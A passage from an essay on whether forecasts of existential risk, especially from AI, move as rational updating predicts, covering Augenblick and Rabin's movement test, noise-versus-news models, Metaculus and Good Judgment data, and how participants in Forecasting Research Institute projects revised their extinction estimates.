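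Going over budget doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, because the budget is an average over everything that might have happened. Under Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of moving more than 20 times the budget. For a forecaster who starts at 3%, that limit is 0.582, or 647 swings. The true limit is probably much lower. For a series that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin tighten the bound from 5 to about 2.07, and they suspect the real figure is near 1.31. But even a fraction of 647 swings is more revisions than anyone has made to a survey answer about extinction.

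Even an estimate that regularly moves back and forth can be rational. Augenblick and Rabin describe two politicians who take turns risking a career-ending gaffe, with a one in four chance of making one each turn. As long as neither does, each politician's chance of winning alternates between 3/7 and 4/7.

Too little movement is even harder to establish from one series. Someone who estimates 3% every year and ignores new information shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass the test perfectly until the outcome is known.

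The usual remedy is to average over many questions, since the average excess should then be close to zero. From simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a standard significance test is safe only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 3% and runs until the answer is known contributes 0.0291 on average, so the test needs about 100 such questions. They must also be independent. A hundred people who all raised their estimate of AI risk after GPT-4 appeared are much closer to one observation than to a hundred.

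### When steady drift is rational

In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Gregory Lewis argues that a good estimate can be more likely to rise than to fall. The martingale property requires only that the average of the possible future estimates equal the present one, so a large chance of a small rise can balance a small chance of a large fall. Lewis is responding to a common misreading of the property. Many people think it makes a rise and a fall equally likely, and that a forecaster whose estimate keeps creeping in one direction should have noticed the trend and moved all the way at once.

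Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Since Macron was the favourite, the next piece of evidence would probably be good for him. Good news might raise the estimate to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. If several pieces of good news arrive in a row, the estimate will climb steadily, even though each update was rational.

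Estimates for unlikely events normally drift downward as evidence arrives. Someone who puts a risk at 3% thinks the event probably won't happen, and so should usually expect reassuring evidence. Carlsmith suggests that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to grow less worried over time, and that if they keep growing more worried, something may have gone wrong.

There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits one to the AI researcher Katja Grace. In her example, you are in a boat on a river and are 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely you will see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. In the same way, someone who thinks that highly advanced AI will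 probably arrive, and will probably be safe, may rationally become more worried as it approaches. But the expected rise is small. A person who jumps from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign must have learned something else or been wrong about their own beliefs.

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* also defends gradual revision in one direction, and mentions rising concern about AI as an example. But forecasters whose estimates drift are not necessarily rational, because people who update too slowly drift too. Lewis would tell them apart by their record over many questions. A slow updater's later estimates become steadily more underconfident, while a rational forecaster's stay calibrated, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that a strict form of calibration is equivalent to a martingale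 property and proposes a statistical test for it. Neither check works for human extinction, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

### Deadlines and surviving to see them

Estimates drift most predictably when the question has a deadline, because the risk should fall as the remaining time shrinks, even if nobody learns anything about the danger itself. If the risk of extinction over the next 75 years is 10%, and the chance is the same each year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/75), or about 0.14%. After 25 safe years, 50 remain, and the estimate should be 1 − 0.9^(50/75), or 6.8%.

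This decline is consistent with the martingale property. In the first year, the forecaster expects to almost certainly lower the estimate by 0.13 percentage points, but there is a 0.14% chance that a disaster will raise it from 10% to 100%. Since 0.14% of that 90-point rise is about 0.13 points, it offsets the decline on average.

An estimate that stays flat may therefore hide growing concern. Someone who still says 10% when only 50 years remain has raised their implied yearly risk by half, from 0.14% to 0.21%. With a rolling period such as "the next hundred years", the event changes with each estimate, so neither the martingale property nor the movement theorem constrains how the answers should change.

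When the event is extinction, the other half of the balance, the jump to 100%, never appears in the data, because researchers can only study series from worlds in which humanity survived. In the example, 25 safe years produce a total movement of about 0.00004, while uncertainty falls from 0.090 to 0.063. The excess movement is therefore −0.027, and the forecaster seems to have moved far too little. The missing movement occurs in the roughly 1 in 29 futures in which disaster strikes during those years. Among survivors, we should expect rational forecasters' average excess movement to be below zero. An average of exactly zero would be a sign that people were moving too much or raising their estimates of the yearly risk.

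How far below zero it falls depends on whether disasters give warning. For an estimate of 3%, the expected movement in futures where humanity survives could be almost nothing if extinction would come without warning, or about 0.02 if the estimate moves up or down one percentage point at a time, as in Kwa's model. It can't be more than 0.03. This problem mostly goes away for a global catastrophe that most people survive.

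Researchers also disagree about whether forecasters should lower their estimates because humanity has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record has no such bias. The answer affects how fast estimates should fall. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a person who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% would, after 25 safe years, consider the lower figure 56% likely. That revision is legitimate if Thomas is right, but it is small, and the approaching deadline has much more effect over the same period.

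### Should a forecaster who expects surprises stay near 50%?

Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, takes a more restrictive view, drawn from finance. He treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Taleb argues that the more uncertain the future is, the closer this price should be to 50% and the less it should move. On this view, forecasters of the 2016 US presidential election who said they were very uncertain should not have given Donald Trump a chance between 0.1% and 3%, or cut an estimate from 48% to 15%.

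A simple random-walk model shows why greater uncertainty about future changes moves a forecast towards 50%. If a candidate has a share *y* of the vote in the polls and needs ℓ to win, the chance of winning is Φ((*y* − ℓ)/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is the standard deviation of the change in that share before the election. For a candidate at 52% who needs 50%, the chance is 98% if *s* is one percentage point, 69% if it is four points and 54% if it is twenty.

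Clayton accepts this part but rejects the conclusion that forecasts should be steady. If opinion is very volatile, the polls also swing more, and the two effects roughly cancel. In Clayton's model of an evenly balanced race, the forecast at the halfway point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, however volatile the polls are. So the website FiveThirtyEight could rationally have moved Hillary Clinton's chances between 55% and 85% over the last five months of the campaign.

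In a reply with Dhruv Madeka, reprinted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb objects that a trader prices an option from today's polls and the volatility still to come, rather than from prices at the start of the race. He and Madeka also soften the claim, saying that probabilities need not be 50% but that there is a "headwind" towards that level. Clayton's argument about steadiness seems stronger to me, because a forecast pulled towards 50% at any given moment can still move a long way over time.

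The reply does usefully show how to profit from a volatile forecaster. A trader who sells when the estimate is above its starting value and buys when it is below, in proportion to the gap, can earn the total movement minus the square of the net change. If the forecaster moves from 3% to 6% and back, and will trade at those prices, the trader earns 0.0018 per dollar of payout, the same as the excess movement in the table above. The trader can close the position before the outcome, so even a bet on extinction could make money.

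Volatility pushes an election forecast towards 50% because an election is a contest around a threshold, and extra volatility makes it easier to end up on either side. This effect mostly disappears for a remote risk such as extinction. A person who finds a 1% risk and a 9% risk equally plausible should say 5%, and their uncertainty between the two doesn't push the answer towards 50%.

A weaker version of Taleb's claim does apply here, because it follows from the movement theorem. Expected movement can't exceed *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. Anyone who expects a total movement of 0.1 before learning the answer must therefore have a current estimate between 11% and 89%. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see a 10% chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 5%, because that possibility alone requires a current estimate of at least 0.5%.

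### Threshold martingales

All these limits depend on probabilities lying between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no comparable limit for forecasts of a quantity, such as the expected number of deaths in a pandemic, unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. Foster and Stine (2021) avoid this problem in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* by turning the quantity into a probability. The forecaster gives a full distribution for the quantity, and the researcher picks a threshold and tracks the probability that the final value will fall below it. If the forecaster is rational, this probability is a martingale.

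The researcher can choose the threshold so that every series starts at the same probability, π. The squared revisions in each series should then add up to π(1 − π) on average, even if the questions otherwise differ greatly. In a simulation of 250 series with π at 0.75, Foster and Stine found an average sum of 0.179 (standard error 0.02), close to the theoretical 0.1875.

They then tried the method on 1,161 professional basketball games, with the score every 15 seconds. The estimated chance of a home win should have had a total movement of 0.25. A model that ignored the time left averaged 0.437, because it gave a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as in the last ten seconds. A model that included the time left averaged 0.377. A further correction to that model's forecasts lowered the average to 0.253 and slightly reduced their error.

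The approach could help with catastrophic risks short of extinction. A panel might give a distribution for the death toll of the worst pandemic before 2050. A researcher could then choose a toll that the panel initially gives a 25% chance of being exceeded, and track how that probability changes. The budget for movement would be 0.1875, compared with 0.001 for a risk of 0.1%, so ordinary revisions would be easier to tell from rounding. But a panel could revise sensibly around that toll and still be erratic about the far end of the distribution, where extinction lies. If the researcher chooses a toll near that end, the budget shrinks again and the survivorship problem returns.

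Foster and Stine also need many independent series, and they leave the dependent case for later work. A basketball season has a thousand separate games, whereas forecasts of pandemics, wars and AI all respond to the same few decades of history. Their simulations also suggest patience, because in one series with a short memory, the probability hardly moved for the first 25 of 40 periods. Early observations gave almost no information about the final value. An estimate of extinction by 2100 may stay flat for years for the same reason.

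## What does excessive movement show about noise?

Estimates have excess movement when they move more than the fall in uncertainty can explain. Noise produces excess movement, but so do other faults, and an unusual run of news can produce it even in a rational forecaster's estimates. A simple model of noise also predicts how each revision should relate to the next, which helps to tell these explanations apart.

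### News plus noise

Suppose a forecaster's belief changes only when news arrives, but every published estimate contains a fresh random error. The estimate at time *t* is

*xₜ* = *bₜ* + *eₜ*,

where *bₜ* is the belief and *eₜ* is the error. If *nₜ* is the change in belief since the last estimate, the revision is

*xₜ* − *xₜ₋₁* = *nₜ* + *eₜ* − *eₜ₋₁*.

Assume that news and errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to their own past values. If news has variance ν² and errors have variance σ², a revision has variance ν² + 2σ². The next revision is *nₜ₊₁* + *eₜ₊₁* − *eₜ*. The two revisions share only *eₜ*, which raises one and lowers the other, so their covariance is −σ². Writing *r* for ν²/σ², the correlation between successive revisions is

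−σ²/(ν² + 2σ²) = −1/(2 + *r*).

An estimate that was too high by accident will probably come down next time. The correlation between successive revisions is zero if there is no noise and −0.5 if there is no news. A correlation of −0.4 means that 2 + *r* = 2.5, so *r* is 0.5 and the news has half the variance of the noise. Since each revision contains the errors of both the old and the new estimate, noise then accounts for 80% of the variance of the revisions.

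| Variance of news ÷ variance of noise (*r*) | Correlation of successive revisions | Share of revision variance due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all noise) | −0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 80% |
| 2 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 8 | −0.10 | 20% |
| No noise | 0 | 0% |

A researcher needs at least three answers from each person to calculate this correlation, and a fairly large panel to estimate it precisely. If 100 people answer three times and the correlation is −0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to −0.22, so noise could account for 44% to all of the variance. The true uncertainty would be greater, because panel members react to much of the same news.

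Memory of earlier answers also distorts the result, because errors carry over from one answer to the next. Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, which fades geometrically over longer gaps, and no news arrives. All the movement is then noise, but the correlation between revisions is only −0.1, so the table would put the share of noise at 20%.

The same model predicts excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error adds 2σ² to the expected excess movement of each revision. At low probabilities, a lasting rise in the estimate adds far more than this, so the correlation is a better test for noise in estimates of extinction risk.

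The movement test is better at detecting some other faults. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 50% and overreacted modestly to each piece of evidence. With 100 series of estimates, the movement test detected the overreaction 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a test based on the correlation between successive revisions.

### Tests on real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events. The estimates came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the American intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. Forecasters could revise whenever they wanted, and Augenblick and Rabin added the actual outcome to the end of each series. Overall, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and 64% of the forecasters had more movement than fall in uncertainty. When Augenblick and Rabin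 left the outcomes out, the overall excess rose to 32%.

They then asked how much random error would explain the 20%. At a belief of 50%, the errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which they consider implausibly high. With errors that large, two estimates by the same person would differ by about 15 points on average, even if the person learned nothing in between. That seems too much for slips in reporting a settled belief, but someone may have no settled belief about, say, a change of government in a country they rarely read about, and may form a new impression each time. Augenblick and Rabin accept that random changes in what a person really believes would be a failure of rationality, not just measurement error.

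Forecasters whose estimates showed a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year tended to show it in the second half too. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who had made more estimates than average. Some forecasters may make noisier estimates than others, or be more inclined to overreact.

Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, came much closer to the rational benchmark. Across 286,257 contracts on sporting events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 4.6%. When Augenblick and Rabin removed trades involving very little money, the excess dropped to 1.2%.

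Crowd forecasts on Metaculus tend to reverse, as the noise model predicts. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a rise in the median forecast one day tended to precede a fall the next. The reversals were strongest on questions with few forecasts. On the busiest questions, successive daily changes had a slight positive correlation, perhaps 0.1, but that is a rough reading of scattered data. Questions with few forecasts therefore seem to have more noise, while the crowd may update a little slowly on popular ones.

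On average, Metaculus forecasts also moved more than they should have, though the evidence is weaker. Across 5,335 questions, average movement in the second half of each question's life was 0.0238 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0191, so movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 25%. For 199 questions about artificial intelligence, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144, an excess of about 52%. Tests on individual questions usually could not rule out chance, but a single question rarely provides much evidence. The data also include forecasts of quantities, to which the movement theorem does not directly apply.

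Averaging each Metaculus question's ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction gives −43. This figure is meaningless because the ratio becomes enormous when a question's uncertainty barely changes and negative when its uncertainty rises. Augenblick and Rabin avoid the problem by dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction.

Nearly all of these results come from ordinary forecasting. The Good Judgment questions were about geopolitical events and could be settled during the tournament, and the Betfair contracts were about sport. The Metaculus data include questions that will not close for decades, and probably some about existential risk, but the results do not separate them from the rest.

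### Overreaction can look like noise

A forecaster who reacts too strongly to real news can produce the same correlation as a noisy one. Suppose someone moves twice as far as each piece of news justifies, then reverses the excess at the next revision. Each revision equals 2*nₜ* − *nₜ₋₁*, which has a variance of 5ν². The covariance between successive revisions is −2ν², so the correlation is −0.4, the same as for a forecaster whose noise has twice the variance of the news.

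When there is no news, the forecaster who overreacts stops revising once the last overreaction is corrected, while the noisy one continues. Researchers can therefore tell them apart by comparing quiet weeks with eventful ones, or by asking people the same question again before they have had time to learn anything. They can also compare forecasters with one another, because the estimates of people who overreact to the same news tend to rise and fall together, whereas independent errors do not.

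Experiments suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked them to estimate which deck it came from. The researchers used 16 different mixtures, so the card ranged from nearly useless as evidence to almost conclusive.

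People overreacted when the correct answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. They treated very weak evidence as though it were twice as strong. If *S* is the strength of the evidence in log-odds, the average participant behaved as if it were 0.88*S*^0.76. By that formula, someone starting at 50% moves to about 52% after seeing a card that should move them to 51%, and to only 83% after seeing one that should move them to 90%.

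The paper's explanation is that people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how far it should move them, so they settle on something in between. Consistent with this, participants whose reactions varied more from card to card made larger errors in both directions.

The pattern also appeared in less artificial settings. The final version of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* describes an experiment in which 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances before and after it scored. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket says little about who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Betting markets on about 260,000 sporting events moved too much early on and too little near the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, moved too much when the options had months to run, but not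 in their last two weeks.

If the pattern extends to existential risk, people who follow the news closely will probably revise their estimates too much from week to week, because most of what happens in a week is very weak evidence about whether humanity will survive until 2100. The same people may react too little to a major development. A discovery that multiplies the odds of extinction by nine should raise an estimate from 3% to 22%, but the formula from the card experiment gives only 13%. That 13% is an extrapolation, since the participants never started from a probability as low as 3%. The theory also assumes that people pay attention to the evidence, and many respondents to an annual survey may ignore weak news.

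### Other causes of reversals

Changes in who responds can create reversals even when every individual's belief is stable. Suppose a survey takes a new sample of 100 people each year, and opinions in the population have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The sample mean then has a standard error of one point. If news changes the population's average opinion by about 0.7 points a year, *r* is 0.5 and the correlation between successive changes in the survey result is −0.4. These reversals are still noise in the published estimate, but they come from sampling and don't show whether individuals are consistent.

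Something similar may explain the results for Metaculus. On a question with ten forecasters, one new arrival can shift the median noticeably, and the next may shift it back. Individual inconsistency would also cause more reversals on questions with few forecasters, so we can't tell from the crowd forecast alone whether the reversals come from new arrivals or from people changing their own estimates inconsistently. Separating the two explanations would require recalculating the forecast using only people who were active throughout the period and checking whether the reversals remain.

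Some reversals are rational. Astronomers might find a large asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, then rule out a collision a week later with better measurements. A forecaster who raised their estimate of extinction risk and then lowered it would have been right both times. Over many independent scares, rational revisions don't tend to reverse, because the scares that get worse balance those that fade. But estimates of existential risk cover only a few years and respond to the same few events, so two scares that both faded could make a whole panel of rational forecasters look noisy.

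Jokes and manipulation are a particular concern when nobody will be rewarded for accuracy. If one person enters 99% as a joke, the panel's mean rises, then falls back when that person leaves. Someone else might enter 99% to draw attention to a danger. Large, brief changes by a few accounts would suggest joking or manipulation, as would reversals that appear in the mean but not in the median. Ordinary inconsistency should produce smaller changes across many forecasters.

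Even rewards for accuracy don't guarantee honest answers. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) suspect that some superforecasters cut their estimates almost to zero shortly before a question closed because they were trying to finish first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can enter 0.5% and get a slightly better score 95% of the time. They will score much worse the other 5% of the time, but may accept that for a chance of winning.

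### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues measured noise differently, using outcomes. Their model divides forecast quality into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with what happens, and noise is the remaining variation.

They illustrate the difference with a game that Augenblick and Rabin also use, in which players estimate the chance of two heads in two coin tosses. Someone who sees the first toss moves to 50% or 0%, and all of that variation is information. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and will say 36% before seeing either toss. Someone who mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss will also move to 50% or 0%, but all of that variation is noise.

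For real questions, the model imagines a hidden quantity *Z\**, the sum of all the evidence that bears on the event. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, *Z*, and the three parts are

- bias = E[*Z*] − E[*Z\**]
- information = Cov(*Z*, *Z\**)
- noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z\**).

Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to Good Judgment forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They estimated that removing all noise would improve the Brier score by about 50%, compared with about 25% for removing all bias and about 25% for supplying all the missing information. About an hour of probability training, designed to correct biases, reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70 among people working alone but had almost no effect on bias. In a comparison on 140 questions, noise was 1.02 for untrained individuals and 0.28 for superforecasters.

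These numbers imply very large errors at low probabilities. If an untrained forecaster would say 3% without noise in their reading of the evidence, an error of one standard deviation would change the answer to 0.1% or 26%, depending on its direction. For a superforecaster, the range would be 0.3% to 15%. These ranges come from applying the model's formula to questions about geopolitics, and there is no direct evidence that the formula holds for questions about extinction.

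Noise in this model also includes more than the fresh errors in the news-plus-noise model. A person who has an eccentric opinion about every question and never changes it adds a lot of noise to the group's forecasts but makes no revisions. The result therefore doesn't show that half of forecasters' inaccuracy would appear as inconsistency if someone asked them again. But it does make large random errors a more plausible cause of the 20% excess movement, which came from the same tournament.

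Pooling can reduce the noise that differs from person to person. A follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

The method can't do the same for existential risk. Satopää and colleagues say that separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible", and they needed about 90 to 190 resolved questions for each comparison. If ten people's estimates of extinction risk range from 0.1% to 20%, we can't tell how much of their disagreement reflects better information, because we have no outcomes to check the estimates against.

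### Accurate forecasters revise often, in small steps

Forecasters differ in how often they revise their estimates and by how much. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared these habits with accuracy among 515 Good Judgment forecasters who worked independently on 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that the same answers could not influence both.

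People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate. Their average Brier score was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made infrequent, large ones. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, whom the researchers studied separately, made about five forecasts and changed theirs by 11 points.

Small revisions and frequent revisions seem to help for different reasons. People who made small revisions tended to start with better estimates, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but finished with better estimates, presumably because they had taken in more information. Advising everyone to make smaller revisions would not have worked. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, final accuracy fell by up to 4%.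 Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved it by about 0.3%.

Forecasters seem to have reacted slightly too little to new information. Yet the same study found excess movement on average, especially among people who made large revisions. Those who made small revisions were close to the rational benchmark.

The two findings are compatible if the first estimates were poor. Suppose someone starts at 10% when the available evidence supports 40%, and later moves to 30%. That revision adds 0.16 of excess movement, but a larger one would have been better. The excess comes from the bad first estimate, and telling the person to revise less would make their forecast worse. The average forecaster revised only once per question, so bad first estimates probably explain more of the excess in this study than repeated changes of mind do.

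On Metaculus, too, forecasts were less accurate on questions with more movement (the correlation between movement and the Brier score was 0.26). This might reflect noise, but surprising events also cause large revisions and make the earlier forecasts score worse, so the correlation doesn't show that revising made anyone less accurate.

Small, frequent revisions would be mildly encouraging in a panel on existential risk. They would not prove that its forecasts are accurate, because Atanasov and colleagues studied questions that typically stayed open for about three months, and people could learn from their scores on them.

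### Too little movement

Noise is not the only problem, because if it were, the steadiest forecasters would be the best. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who often re-entered their previous forecast unchanged were less accurate on average than others, after allowing for how often and how far they revised, though some had presumably checked the evidence and found no reason to move.

A forecaster who moves too little leaves outdated information in the estimate. Suppose an event should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk from 3% to 10%, but each year they move only halfway from their last answer to 10%. They will say 6.5% in the first year, 8.3% in the second and 9.1% in the third. The first figure understates the risk by about a third. The squared revisions add up to only about a third of what a single jump to 10% would have produced, so the series looks stable even though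 the estimates are too low.

Noise makes successive revisions negatively correlated, while slow updating makes them positively correlated. If someone always moves only halfway to the estimate the evidence supports, the correlation is +0.5, because each piece of news keeps pushing the estimate in the same direction over several revisions. A forecaster can be both slow and noisy, and the two effects on the correlation can cancel. If this person also adds a fresh error to each published answer, and the errors have a sixth of the variance of the news, the correlation is exactly zero, so this test can't distinguish them from a perfectly rational forecaster.

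Computer models can be too steady as well. Augenblick and Rabin tested FanGraphs, a baseball website that estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, on 11,753 games. Movement was about 7% less than the fall in uncertainty. One possible explanation is that the game had changed, since the algorithm uses how often teams in similar situations won over roughly the previous ten years. If late leads have become safer, a model based on older games will raise a team's chance of winning too little when it takes one. Estimates of existential risk that rely on historical frequencies could have the same problem if new technology has changed the danger.

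A person who gives the same answer every time is the hardest to judge, because they pass the movement test and leave no revisions to calculate a correlation from. They may have weighed each year's news and found that it balanced out, or they may not have thought about the question since the first survey. To find out, a researcher would have to ask what they had learned between surveys, or show them strong evidence and see whether their answer changed.

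## How much have estimates of existential risk moved?

Most of the direct evidence is about artificial intelligence (AI). Three projects have surveyed the same people more than once about AI's risks or its impact, and a series of surveys has asked new samples of AI researchers the same question. Where individual answers are available, they changed far more than the group's typical answer.

### Four months of argument in 2022

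From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated a range of risks to humanity. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and the rest were superforecasters. Over four stages, they explained their estimates, read other people's explanations and could revise their estimates. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

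Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a global catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from it at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

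People who share evidence and update on it rationally should converge, so Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that neither side changed the other's estimates much in four months. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt free to do so because decades would pass before they could be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

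A less damning explanation came from an employee of the institute, who commented on the announcement in a personal capacity and said that most of the experts had already formed considered views on these topics. If they had heard the main arguments before, hearing them again told them nothing new. But it should have been news to many participants on both sides that a skilled group disagreed with them by a factor of six, and learning this had little effect on the medians.

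Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One had never changed their mind much in a written comment thread and wanted to set up calls. Another waited more than a week for feedback on a forecast and had forgotten the details by the time it came. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These accounts suggest that many participants may not have taken in the other side's arguments at all. If so, their estimates stayed steady more because of inattention than because of settled judgment.

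Dropout also makes the experts' figures harder to interpret. Another commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, the experts' median would have risen between the first and last stages without anyone revising an estimate. It could also have stayed level while the remaining experts became less worried. A fair comparison would include only people who answered at both stages.

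The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so participants had less AI news to react to than they would have had a year later. The stability of their estimates over those four months is therefore little evidence of how they would have responded to a major development.

### Sceptics and worriers, asked twice

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides would have converged if they had engaged more seriously. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

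The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. Moderators sat in on most of the calls.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and again at the end. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The report's appendix lists all 22 pairs of estimates, so this is one of the few cases where we can measure how individuals' estimates of existential risk changed.

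| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| First median | 0.10% | 25% |
| Final median | 0.12% | 20% |
| Number who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Number who lowered it | 4 | 6 |
| Number who kept it | 1 | 5 |
| Mean absolute change in percentage points | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Median absolute change in log-odds | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Every row of the table except the medians leaves out one sceptic's change, which corrected a typing error. The last two rows are calculated from the individual estimates.

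The concerned participants moved 20 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points, but the sceptics moved more in log-odds. A typical sceptic's odds rose or fell by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for a typical concerned participant. The sceptics' median hardly moved because their revisions went in both directions. For example, one sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% and another from 0.1% to 0.02%. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

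A test-retest correlation would have hidden most of this movement. Among the 21 people without a typing error, the correlation between first and final log-odds is 0.97, but it was bound to be high because the researchers had recruited these people for their enormous disagreement. The correlation can be this high even when one person's estimate falls from 60% to 30% and another's rises a hundredfold.

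The gap between the groups shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by about a fifth, but by only 8% in log-odds. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group lowering its estimates, and much of that drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

### Why the 22 forecasters revised

GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of this attention. One said that a public statement by leading figures in AI had made a slowdown in research more likely. Another now expected the European Union and the United States to regulate AI in ways that would meaningfully reduce the risk.

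Their revisions look like responses to news. All six changes in the group were downward, which would happen 1 time in 64 if each change were equally likely to go up or down. But people who cited similar events gave them very different weight. The participant who went from 60% to 30% divided their odds by 3.5. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, dividing their odds by 1.3 and 1.2. Five more participants did not change their estimates over the same two months.

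Some of that variation may be reasonable, since a person who already expected governments to act would learn less from seeing them begin. Still, the fall from 60% to 30% was very large for eight weeks. It produced 0.09 of movement, more than a third of the 0.24 that someone at 60% should expect in total before learning the answer.

The sceptics' reasons were more mixed, and some had nothing to do with events or even with AI. One sceptic raised an estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died later. The same person then lowered it to 0.2% after noticing that an economy below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. In effect, this person was answering a slightly different question each time, although the wording had stayed the same.

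Another sceptic, who began at 0.000001% (one in 100 million), applied the martingale property without naming it. During a call, they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that their estimate must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic". The two revisions are the same size in log-odds, although the first corrected an inconsistency and the second was close to pure noise.

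A third sceptic lowered an estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% without explanation, then doubled it to 0.02% because most other people's estimates were higher. The table of first and final answers shows only the net change, from 0.1% to 0.02%. Comparing first and final answers therefore understates how often people changed their minds and misses reversals, which are the clearest sign of noise.

The typing error shows how easily a slip can distort a tiny probability. The participant explained that they had entered one in ten million but meant one in a million. The report's table gives the first answer as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. The correction therefore changed the estimate by a factor of either ten or a thousand, depending on which record is right. An automatic log-odds analysis of the table would count this slip as the largest change of opinion in the study.

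The project provides good evidence that people can engage with each other's arguments for dozens of hours without agreeing, but weaker evidence about how much of the change in their estimates was noise. With only 22 people and two main answers each, we have to rely on their own explanations, and people may give a reason for a change that really came from a passing impression.

### How much they expected to learn by 2030

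The researchers also asked participants how they would change their estimates if particular events happened by 2030. The answers show how much participants expected news to change their estimates.

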